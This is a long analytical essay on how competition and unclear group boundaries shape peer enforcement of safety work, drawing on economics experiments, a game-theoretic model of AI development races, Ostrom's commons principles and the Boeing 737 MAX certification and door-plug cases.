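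That comparison can't show what causes what, so the study also looked at changes over time. US states lifted their restrictions on out-of-state banks in different years, and more firms started up afterwards because credit was easier to get. Trust began to rise about four years after a state's reform, by an estimated 1.6 percentage points or so a year. In a German survey that followed the same people from 2003 to 2013, workers became more trusting when they moved to more competitive industries and less trusting when they moved to less competitive ones.

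The laboratory part took place in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, every player had 10 euros and a new partner. Each euro a player put into the pair's pool became 1.50, which the two shared equally, so the contributor lost 25 cents. For half of the players, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a randomly chosen rival pair. Without rivals, the median contribution started at about 2 euros and fell well below 1. With rivals, it started just under 5 and stayed above 6 for most of the game. Afterwards, 67 percent of the players who had faced rivals said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent of the others.

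VoxEU's *Competition builds trust* suggests that the workplace pattern arises because competition disciplines people to act in their group's interest. Players in the Paris game contributed more because holding back could now lose them the whole pool, and because they saw others contributing. The game had no punishment, and the surveys asked about trust, so "disciplines" does not mean that colleagues punished each other.

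Two experiments combined rivalry with punishment. Abbink, Brandts, Herrmann and Orzen (2010) had groups spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. Spending affected which group won but not the size of the prize, so the groups together would have done best by spending very little. They spent far more than the theory predicted. When members could punish others in their own group, the threat made low spenders contribute more, which raised spending much further and left nearly everyone poorer.

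Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen (2011) had groups that could punish compete against groups that could not. The groups with punishment did better, even though punishment often costs a group more than it gains when it has no rival. People were also more willing to pay for punishment when the competition was tighter.

Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one person hands over money and relies on another to return a fair share. People competing against members of their own group were less trustworthy than people competing against other groups or not competing at all. A developer that ranks its engineers against each other for bonuses may therefore lose some of the cohesion that an outside rival would otherwise create.

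### Colleagues judge effort more than obedience

In these games a contribution is a number on a screen, but at work people have to decide for themselves what counts as a contribution. Horton (2010), in *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity*, studied how they decide, using workers who did not know they were in an experiment. He hired them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to label photographs. After labelling a picture, most of them evaluated another worker's work. They recommended whether the employer should pay for it and divided a 9-cent bonus between themselves and the other worker.

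When the other worker had written twelve labels, 92 percent of evaluators recommended payment and gave away 4.9 cents on average. When the other worker had written only one, 50 percent recommended payment, and the average fell to 3.5 cents. The evaluators lost nothing from a stranger's laziness, since it made no extra work for them. Those who had written more labels themselves were harsher, and each extra label was associated with a drop of about 5.5 percentage points in their likelihood of recommending payment.

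Hard workers might simply be stricter people, so Horton changed how hard some of them worked. After their second label, half of the workers saw a message saying that three was probably enough. They produced 3.0 labels on average, compared with 6.2 for the others. They were then more lenient towards the same poor piece of work. Of those who saw the message, 67 percent recommended paying for it, compared with 57 percent of the others, and they gave its author 3.9 cents instead of 3.1. Horton warns that this could start a vicious cycle in an organisation, as people who see bad work do less themselves and punish less, which gives others less reason to work hard. Managers who tell a safety team that a quick check will do could start the same cycle, by getting one thin test and making the engineer who ran it less likely to object to the next one.

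Another experiment tested whether workers would enforce an instruction. The employer told everyone to write exactly two labels, and repeated this with each picture. Workers then evaluated work with either two labels or eleven. About 87 percent of each group recommended payment, and those who saw eleven labels gave a slightly larger bonus, although that difference could be due to chance. Seeing eleven labels also made workers less likely to follow the instruction themselves. On the next picture, 50 percent of them wrote exactly two labels, compared with 67 percent of those who had seen the correct work.

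Horton concluded that workers punish low effort and not failure to follow the employer's instructions. This goes a bit further than the evidence, because the rule-breakers had produced too many labels. In a later version, *The Causes of Peer Effects in Production*, Horton and Zeckhauser (2016) point out that evaluators may have thought the employer could ignore the surplus labels and may have been reluctant to punish somebody over a technicality. Skipping a safety test isn't harmless in that way, and colleagues may well judge it differently. But the experiments do suggest that people forgive a lot when they can see effort, so colleagues might be lenient with an engineer who works through three weekends to get a model out but drops half of the required tests.

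The reverse problem may be just as serious. Horton notes that a difficult procedure may be hard to replace with an easier one that works better, because people who switch can look as if they are shirking. An engineer who replaced 300 repetitive tests with 40 well-chosen ones might face the same suspicion.

### What colleagues would enforce in a race

Together, the experiments suggest that competition makes members enforce more strongly whatever they think will help their group win. Rivalry should therefore make engineers readier to criticize a colleague who skips a test if they believe that a safety failure would lose them the race. But if they believe that the first release wins, they would instead punish a colleague who asks for two more weeks of testing.

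For the employee with $10 million of stock, confronting a colleague who skipped a test was worth $360, assuming that the test delayed nothing. If the test delays the release by two weeks, it costs the employee $9,000 on balance. Talking a careful colleague out of running it is then worth $3,240 at the same 36 percent success rate, nine times as much as confronting the colleague who skipped it.

All this is an inference, because none of the experiments gave players a safety task separate from the contest, and most of the experiments on rivalry did not allow punishment. There are also good reasons to doubt the inference.

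People don't seem to calculate what they or their group will gain when they punish. Fehr and Gächter's players paid to punish strangers and had nothing to gain by it. Horton and Zeckhauser argue that workers judge their peers by a sense of fairness about relative effort, which would explain why the hardest workers were the harshest. An engineer who has just spent two weeks on a tedious set of tests could easily resent a colleague who spent an afternoon on theirs, whether or not the shortcut helped the firm. That anger would protect safety work even in a race, but only if most of the team does the tests properly. On a team where almost everyone takes the shortcut, few people have done the tedious work that would make them angry.

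The Paris experiment gives another reason for doubt. Players became as trusting after seeing a rival pair contribute a lot as after seeing their own partner do so, even though a generous rival could cost them money. They seem to have learned something about people in general, not just loyalty to their team. If competition makes employees more cooperative towards everyone, it could also make them more careful about people an unsafe model might harm. But contributing in the game helped a player's partner and harmed nobody except, at times, the rival pair, so the result is weak evidence that employees would give up a lead to protect strangers.

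The inference is also a little weaker because the students in Boston rarely punished high contributors, and several of the leading AI developers are American. I would not put much weight on this, since the developers' staff come from all over the world and a slow tester, unlike a generous player, costs colleagues money.

### When AI firms punish each other

A careful developer might also try to slow down a careless one. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between firms to dominate a field of AI.

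A safe firm pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and firms that finish together share it. With probability p, an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns more.

If the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, the outcome depends on s and p. Two unsafe firms reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better by being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

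p > 1 − 1/s.

Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe firm wins half the prize against another safe firm and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm wins the whole prize against a safe firm and half against another unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safety earns more only when 1/2 is greater than (3/2)s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose unsafe firms are 50 percent faster. When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, firms do best by taking the risk, and they do. Above 78 percent, they develop safely without outside pressure. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off developing safely, but unsafe development takes over.

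Han and colleagues then add firms that always develop safely and punish a rival that skipped precautions in the previous round. In practice a firm could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. Punishing slows the rival down, but it also takes time away from the punisher's own work. If it slows both firms by the same amount, x, their condition for punishers to have the advantage over unsafe firms becomes, in a long race, roughly

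p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With s at 1.5, a punisher that gives up half its own speed lowers the threshold from 78 to about 71 percent. One that stops its own development completely lowers it to 60 percent, while the rival continues at a third of its former speed. Lowering the threshold to 33 percent, which would cover the whole range where safety needs support, requires an x of 1.5, and then neither firm ever finishes.

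This ruinous strategy can spread because an unsafe firm that takes longer to win earns less per round, while punishers lose time only when they meet unsafe firms. Strong punishment can therefore improve safety even when it is very inefficient, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas, according to Han and colleagues, the punisher's loss has to be small relative to the punishment's effect.

Second-order free-riding also occurs among firms. Once unsafe firms have gone, a safe firm that never punishes does as well as one that punishes. Safe firms that don't punish can then spread, unsafe firms can exploit them, and the cycle starts again.

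Punishment works best when it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. If it cuts the rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.8, the punisher wins the race. This advantage doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, two unsafe firms earn 1.2 times as much as two safe ones (1.5 × 0.8), but punishment this effective can still push firms towards safety. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

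The label makes sense only because a disaster in the model hurts only the firm that caused it. If the public or the other firms also suffered, as they do in Gan's model of three labs, speed would be best for everyone over a smaller range of risks, and some of this apparent over-restraint would be beneficial.

Firms in the model can also reward each other, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with a safe rival to speed it up. Rewards do not cause over-restraint, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, but prefer punishment when the risk is clearly high. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. A safe firm that accepts help without giving any also always does better than a safe firm that gives help.

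Only safe firms punish in this model. Han and colleagues mention that a firm might also slow down a rival for its own advantage, for example with a cyberattack, but they leave that possibility out. Including it could change the result a great deal, because in models of the public-goods game, punishment may no longer increase cooperation once free riders can punish contributors too.

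## Studies of groups whose membership is unclear

Participants in the punishment experiments knew who was in their group. Each of Fehr and Gächter's students, for example, could punish only three other people. Membership can be less clear at a large AI developer, where an engineer may report to one team, spend half the week with another and send results to an outside assessor. If the engineer skips a test, colleagues may disagree about whether the test was the engineer's duty and whether they have a right to object. Some may not benefit from careful testing and so have little reason to object. The engineer may also be able to avoid the dispute by moving to another team or company.

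A group boundary is the shared understanding of who belongs to a group, owes it duties and may enforce its rules. Most evidence on what happens when people lack that understanding comes from fishing and farming communities, a game played in Papua New Guinea, and teams in ordinary companies.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Each user gains by taking more and bears only part of the damage, a problem closely related to free riding. Ostrom compared communities that had managed their resource well with others that had failed, and in 1990 she proposed eight principles that characterised the successful ones. Many scholars had believed that only private ownership or government control could stop such communities from ruining their resource. She won the Nobel prize in economics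 in 2009 for her work on shared resources.

Four of the principles bear most directly on enforcement. In the communities that lasted, people knew who was entitled to use the resource and where its boundaries were. Users, or monitors who answered to them, kept watch. Penalties started mild and became harsher for serious or repeated offences, which Ostrom called graduated sanctions. Users could also settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.

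Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested all eight in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 later studies and coded 77 individual cases, recording whether each community had succeeded and which principles it met. They split the boundary principle in two, because a village may know exactly who its fishers are without knowing where its fishing ground stops. They also separated the presence of monitors from the question of whom the monitors answer to. Their counts of successful communities were as follows:

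| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Monitors check on users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |

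Communities with unclear membership almost always failed. Having a clear boundary around the resource mattered less. The strongest result in the table concerns the monitors' accountability, and two forests in Nepal show how that accountability can work. In Jylachitti, local users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised them. In Dhulkhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much timber.

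An internal checking team at an AI developer looks a lot like the Dhulkhel guards if its pay and promotions depend on executives who want an early release. Making the team answer to the engineers instead would not recreate the arrangement in Jylachitti. Villagers who let their guards sleep lose their own timber, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company, so the public is the closer equivalent of the villagers.

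The counts can't show that clear boundaries cause success, because a community whose fishery is already collapsing may lose control over who fishes there. One study of 95 Indian forests found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after the damage had started. Cox and colleagues also left a principle blank whenever a case study didn't mention it or was too vague, so each row of the table covers a different set of communities. Researchers may have been more likely to mention boundaries when boundaries seemed to explain the outcome, but such selective reporting would have to be extensive to account for the whole gap between 31 of 39 and 2 of 24. Cox and colleagues remain uncertain whether the association holds in groups much larger than a village.

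The boundary principle attracted more criticism than any other, most of it theoretical. Critics argued that it is too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, which a fixed boundary would make harder. Several of these critics wanted a boundary that could move and still opposed opening the land to everybody.

That objection has some force for an AI developer, where people change projects every few months. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013) give what seems the right answer in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*. They point out that hunter-gatherers constantly regroup, and that the same men may follow different rules when raiding another village than when hunting. Membership can be fluid as long as everyone knows, on each occasion, who is in the group and what it is trying to do. An engineer can therefore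 belong to a product team on Monday and a testing team on Tuesday, provided that both teams agree on which of them is responsible for the safety test.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the principles hold for nearly any group whose members must cooperate, citing schools and neighbourhoods as examples. On the West Side of Buffalo, New York, residents organised one block at a time against decaying houses and drug dealing. They could not write the building code, but they watched for violations. They tried persuasion first, and if an owner refused, they called city inspectors, who could take the owner to a housing court with a judge willing to act. Engineers who have no say over a developer's safety framework could enforce it in much the same way, but only if someone fills the judge's role. These are a few chosen examples, not a test like the one on fisheries and forests, and Wilson and colleagues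 called for a systematic study of business groups.

### Whose victim, and whose offender

People may enforce a rule unevenly across a group boundary even when they know where the boundary lies. *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes an experiment on this that the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other. One player received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a second player, who had no say. A third player had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing the first. Each kina spent took 3 away from the first player.

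The researchers varied which players came from the same group. Calling the first player the offender and the second the victim, the results were:

| Who belonged to the same group | Punishment of selfish offenders |
|---|---|
| Victim and punisher | Strongest |
| All three | Strong |
| Offender and victim | Much weaker |
| Offender and punisher | Much weaker |

People mainly protected their own group. They punished hard whenever the victim belonged to it, though somewhat less if the offender did too. The first players anticipated this leniency and were less likely to share equally when the person who could punish them was from their own group. People also protected outsiders to some extent, and in every combination of groups they punished more as the split became more unfair.

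Suppose an engineer skips a safety test and a colleague finds out. Both work for the developer, but most of the people the model might harm do not, so this case matches the last row of the table. If the developer made the same team deal with whatever went wrong after release, including at weekends, some of the victims would be colleagues, and the case would match the second row instead. Employees of one company may feel much less bonded than members of an indigenous community, which would weaken both effects.

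The top row is a worry for outside assessors, because an assessor whose findings delay a launch is an outsider who has hurt insiders, the combination that drew the heaviest punishment. In a later paper, *Parochial reciprocity*, however, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues see little evidence that people want to harm outsiders for its own sake. They argue that people retaliate against actual or expected harm to their group. If so, the staff's treatment of an assessor should depend on whether they see the assessor as a threat to the launch or as help in avoiding a disaster.

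### Teams that disagree about who is on them

The players in Papua New Guinea learned which group each of the others came from. Employees often have to work out for themselves which group a colleague belongs to, and they disagree surprisingly often.

*Fuzzy Teams* (Mortensen, 2008) surveyed 378 people in 39 formal teams, each with a name and an official roster, at a multinational software company. Respondents saw their manager's list of members and could confirm or correct it, which should have nudged them towards agreement. In 28 of the teams (72 percent), members still disagreed about who was on the team.

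Mortensen measured disagreement about who was on a team by comparing each pair of respondents and dividing the number of people they disagreed about by the number of people either had named. If one names A, B, C and D and the other names A, B, C and F, they disagree about two people out of five, or 40 percent. In teams with any disagreement, the average was 22 percent, or about two of every nine people a pair named.

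Team members disagreed more about who was on the team when they gave it a smaller share of their time, when they relied on each other less, or when some of them relied heavily on a person whom others hardly needed. A safety specialist on loan to a product team two days a week fits this description fairly well. However, teams agreed more when their members had distinctive jobs or training, and a lone safety specialist among product developers is easy to notice.

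Teams that disagreed more about who was on the team rated their own performance lower, and ratings from a smaller group of managers broadly matched. Mortensen traced this mainly to members not knowing who knew what. A survey like this can't rule out that poor performance also makes people vaguer about who is on the team. *Constructing the Team*, a later article, develops the same idea with 38 software and product development teams, but its sample is so similar that it should probably not count as independent confirmation.

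Mortensen expected disagreement about membership to cause conflict as well, but found no sign that it did. Colleagues can apparently refer to "the evaluation team" for months while having different people in mind, so the problem is easy to miss until someone has to be held responsible. Such disagreement may also affect which standards people learn, since Mortensen suggests that employees pick up a team's norms from the people they regard as teammates. One tester may learn from colleagues who spend two weeks on a test and another from colleagues who spend an afternoon, and both will believe they are following the team's practice.

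The disagreement is worse at the top of companies. *Why Teams Don't Work* (Coutu, 2009), an interview with the psychologist J. Richard Hackman, describes research that he, Ruth Wageman and two colleagues did on more than 120 top teams around the world. Almost every team thought it had set clear boundaries, but when the researchers asked members to describe their team, fewer than 10 percent of the teams agreed about who was on it. Hackman said the chief executive was often to blame, and may be afraid of excluding anyone or add people for political reasons.

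These results cast doubt on the usual way of checking whether a team's membership is clear. One questionnaire that Wageman and Hackman helped to design, which Penn State CTSI (a research institute at Pennsylvania State University) reproduces, asks people to rate the accuracy of the statement that "team membership is quite clear". The executives would presumably have rated it as accurate. A developer would learn more by asking each person separately to list who is responsible for a given safety test and then comparing the lists.

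Mortensen thought managers would do better to change the work so that the intended team members need each other to finish it. Publishing a better roster would not be enough, since the teams he studied already had rosters.

### How unclear boundaries defeat enforcement

None of these studies looked at sanctions for skipping safety work, but they suggest four ways that unclear membership could prevent or misdirect such sanctions. The four problems need different remedies. The examples are invented.

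When it is unclear which group a worker belongs to, colleagues may not feel entitled to object to shirking. Suppose a developer lends a tester from its evaluation group to the team building a coding agent. The tester runs 90 of 300 required tests and marks the set complete. The coding team notices but assumes that the evaluation group sets the standard for its own people, while the evaluation group assumes that the coding team agreed to a shorter list. In Freeman and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for keeping quiet about a shirking colleague was that speaking up was the supervisor's job, and here each group can leave that job to a different supervisor. Appeals to conscience would do little, since everyone involved may already care a great deal about safety. Naming one person who must accept or reject the results would probably solve the problem.

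**Two groups impose opposite sanctions.** The same tester now wants to run all 300 tests, which will take two more weeks. The head of evaluations would criticise any shortcut, but the head of the coding team will write in the tester's review that the tester delayed a launch. In *Senior Leadership Teams*, Wageman, Nunes and colleagues (2008) describe executives similarly torn between the unit they run and the top team they belong to, and say that most would rather get on with what they call their real job. Boeing's engineers faced a harder version of this conflict when they answered to both their employer and the aviation regulator.

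A sanction for delaying a launch deters more than an equal sanction for careless testing, because delays are much easier to see than thin tests. In the firm of 100 people, with a rival close behind, an engineer gained 18 by shirking, and a sanction of 36 was enough to deter it if the firm caught half of all cases. If the coding team also penalizes anyone who delays the launch by 10, shirking is worth 28 and the sanction against it has to rise to 56. At that detection rate, offsetting each unit of punishment for delay takes two units of punishment for shirking. The head of evaluations could threaten a larger sanction, but it would be simpler to take away the coding team's say in the tester's review.

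**The punished person leaves without losing anything.** A monitoring engineer closes 400 alarms without reading them. A colleague complains, and the manager postpones the engineer's promotion. Three weeks later the engineer joins a competitor for higher pay, with a reputation for working quickly. The colleague has made an enemy and gained nothing, and the rest of the team will remember that.

No sanction can hurt someone more than leaving the group would. If an engineer would lose 12 units by moving to a competitor, a sanction of 50 takes away only 12, because the engineer can leave instead. With a one-in-two chance of detection, a shirker loses 6 on average, which is less than the 8 gained by shirking even before rivalry increased the burden of taking care. Mild sanctions also weaken when people can leave easily. Wilson and colleagues think that a gentle reminder works in small communities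 because expulsion is always possible, and for most of human history expulsion was close to a death sentence. Cox and colleagues likewise report that cooperation tends to be weaker where people depend less on the shared resource, as in irrigation communities with closer links to towns and markets.

Stock that employees forfeit when they resign would make leaving more expensive for careful employees as well as for shirkers. An employee whose manager punishes them for insisting on a test may have no better protection than a job offer from a more cautious developer. A firm also gets some benefit when a shirker leaves, because it no longer has to rely on that person's work. The industry as a whole benefits less, particularly if people who dislike careful testing gather at the developer that requires the least of it.

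**Helping an outsider is punished as disloyalty.** An outside assessor asks whether the developer tested a model on tasks that last several days. An employee answers truthfully that the team planned 40 such tests and ran 12, and the launch slips by a month. Nobody disputes the answer, but colleagues stop inviting the employee to planning meetings, and the employee's next performance review includes a comment about "poor judgement". The employee and those who punish them work for the same firm and may agree about the tests, but they disagree about whether the assessor is part of the effort to make the model safe or a stranger the team owes nothing.

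Hackman told Coutu that every team needs a "deviant" who asks why it is doing something at all, and that team leaders often crack down on such people or force them out. A colleague who raises doubts within the team is still one of its members. If they take the same doubts to an assessor, the others can treat it as a question of loyalty and never discuss the 28 missing tests.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A developer has to keep some things secret, such as unpatched security flaws, and an employee who reveals them to an outsider may do harm. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 was partly about how far staff may go in dealing with an outside assessor. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by deciding before an assessment begins what the assessor may ask and who may answer. Otherwise, colleagues and managers will decide after the launch has slipped,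 when they are angry.

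## Boeing: engineers who answer to both employer and regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft model meets its safety rules before an airline in the United States can fly it. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets companies do certification work on its behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009, and more than 1,000 of its employees approve designs, witness tests, inspect aircraft or handle paperwork for the regulator. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, manufacturers routinely do more than 90 percent of the certification work on large aircraft.

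A delegated engineer has to apply the FAA's rules even if this delays a delivery, but Boeing decides the engineer's salary, assignments and promotion. Managers who want an aircraft out of the factory therefore have power over the people who must approve it.

### Competing with the A320neo

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure from a new Airbus model, the A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). One selling point of the MAX was that pilots of older 737s could switch to it without expensive simulator training. The committee's chairs, DeFazio and Larsen (2019), wrote that Boeing was advertising this in 2014, years before the FAA decided what training pilots would need.

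That promise gave Boeing a reason to avoid safety features that pilots would have to learn to use, because the added training could lose the company its selling point. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, gives the example of synthetic airspeed, a safety technology that Boeing left out. It would have added cost and might have required more training.

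The MAX also had new flight-control software, MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether this made the aircraft vulnerable if the sensor failed, and in June 2016 engineers questioned whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. The House report found that their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did too little about them. MCAS was central to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

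Some engineers spoke up, but they had no power to stop the design. Delegated engineers had some power because they could withhold approval.

### What delegated engineers told Boeing in 2016

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about "undue pressure", and 523 of them replied. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Transportation Committee, which printed Boeing's slides in a hearing record:

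| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident the process will deal with the issue effectively | 82% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report it | 29% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |

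The two figures that critics of Boeing usually quote, 39 and 29 percent, are correct. The House report describes the 39 percent as people who believed they had experienced undue pressure, which is a little stronger than the statement they agreed with. Of those who perceived such pressure, 80 percent perceived it more than once, though only 15 percent chose "several times" or "frequently". Some respondents complained that they had no neutral answer, which could have raised or lowered the figures.

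When a congressman asked about the 39 percent in 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 percent understood the reporting process. But some respondents who knew how to report pressure still feared the consequences. Ninety percent were comfortable raising pressure with their managers and 29 percent worried about the consequences, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent were in both groups.

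Respondents wrote that their immediate managers tended to understand the problem and that concerns more often came from higher up. They also mentioned workload, schedules and confusion about their two roles. According to Boeing's slides, its senior experts often had to develop cheaper ways to show that a design met the rules, and some of them then had to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether to accept those methods. Boeing concluded that conflict was most likely when the method was new, and advised managers to give the two jobs to different people.

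Boeing's definition of undue pressure also included using salary planning to threaten someone, allowing too little time for the work, and "shopping" for another delegated engineer who would agree with management.

The FAA also looked into the problem, interviewing about 50 delegated engineers between August 2016 and January 2017. According to Boeing's slides, it found no pressure that had gone unaddressed. If the survey's rate held for this group, about 20 of the 50 would have experienced pressure. Perhaps Boeing had dealt with every case, or perhaps engineers were less open with an FAA interviewer than in a questionnaire. Either way, the FAA's interviews did not pick up a worry that was common among the staff.

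### A manager who wanted to stop the line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he told senior managers that schedule pressure was endangering safety and recommended shutting down the production line. Boeing kept it running, and Pierson took early retirement in August.

By early September the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule, according to a Seattle Times report that the House committee cites. Some work groups asked for a pause to catch up. Managers replied that a pause was impossible because it would affect suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price.

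After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, then to Boeing's lawyers, and in February 2019 to every member of the board. The board did not reply. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after that letter. Boeing did not cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 until April 2019.

Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and told him what it had done. Pierson denies receiving any such information. Muilenburg acknowledged competitive pressure but said it never took priority over safety. The House report found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash, so his account is evidence only of how Boeing treated a warning.

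Pierson's case also complicates the usual picture of retaliation, because he left voluntarily and Boeing could keep to its schedule by not acting on what he said. An employee who expects to be ignored has little reason to risk even mild disapproval.

### Who sets a delegated engineer's pay

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel conducted more than 250 interviews at six sites and examined seven surveys. It published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

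Boeing had already reorganised its delegated staff to give them more independence. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some in place, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough first. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. A delegated engineer's company supervisor had authority over the engineer's pay and career, and also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

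Some delegated staff told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Sanctions like these are hard to prove, because a manager can always give a business reason for moving someone to another project, and the engineer may never know whether it was the real one.

Reporting channels had a similar weakness, because managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Employees did not trust Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting system, to keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that managers recorded these informal reports and dealt with them systematically.

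Separating the two groups also caused problems. Some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with delegated colleagues, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. The FAA also blurred the boundary by asking delegated staff about matters beyond their formal duties, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers. This made them informants on their employer, and the panel recommended that the FAA stop asking such questions.

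The FAA did not always support these engineers either. The House committee found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The expert panel heard of cases in which Boeing reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both FAA specialists and Boeing's delegated staff without consulting them. An engineer could therefore anger a supervisor by withholding approval, only for someone at the FAA to grant it.

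### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Eight people had minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*.

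Investigators traced the accident to a repair at the Renton factory in September 2023. Somebody had to open the plug so that staff of Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems could fix rivets beside it. Workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and never put them back, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Nobody made the required record of the removal. According to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*, nobody with the right experience was present when workers closed the plug, and nobody checked the work afterward.

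Without a record, an inspector had no reason to look for missing bolts, and each group could assume the other had finished the job. Colleagues can't object to a skipped step if they don't know it was required, and managers can't penalize anyone for it unless they can find out who was responsible.

Individual discipline would probably not have prevented the accident, since workers who never learned a procedure can fail to follow it without shirking. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not preparing and supervising its workers well enough for them to follow its parts removal process consistently. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated and systemic problems with that process.

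Pressure to deliver aircraft may have contributed, but the investigation did not settle this. A long work stoppage at Boeing limited the NTSB's survey of the company's safety culture, according to AvGeekery, an aviation website. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reported that Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality.

### Pressure to sign

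In September 2025 the FAA proposed penalties of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the case concerned hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton and Spirit's in Wichita, Kansas. But the FAA also said that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The delegated employee had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

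This is an allegation in a proposed penalty, not the outcome of a contested case. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal and pointed to the safety and quality plan it introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). If the allegation is right, the pressure came more than four years after the second crash, and after Boeing had retrained managers and reorganised the unit.

The FAA had made similar allegations before. It said that managers outside the delegated unit had put undue pressure on the unit's members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both MAX crashes. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

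Penalties of this size are trivial for Boeing, and the company pays them, not the person who applied the pressure. The FAA has stronger measures. After the door plug accident, it temporarily limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It returned this power only partly, starting September 29, 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Measures like these take away the speed that managers hope to gain by rushing, because a manager who pushes one aircraft through a week early may cause the FAA to slow down every aircraft after it.

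### What Boeing changed, and what the surveys measured

Boeing's bonuses used to give safety little weight. The expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual bonus for 2022, so about $2,000 of a $50,000 award depended on it. Executives' long-term awards required them to complete a safety management course, but completing it doesn't show that they managed safety well.

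Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60 percent of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division for 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes quality and covers only one division. Still, the change is large and gives managers a financial reason to care about more than deliveries and profit. The incentive also depends on what Boeing counts as good quality, a difficulty Microsoft faced when it added security to every employee's review.

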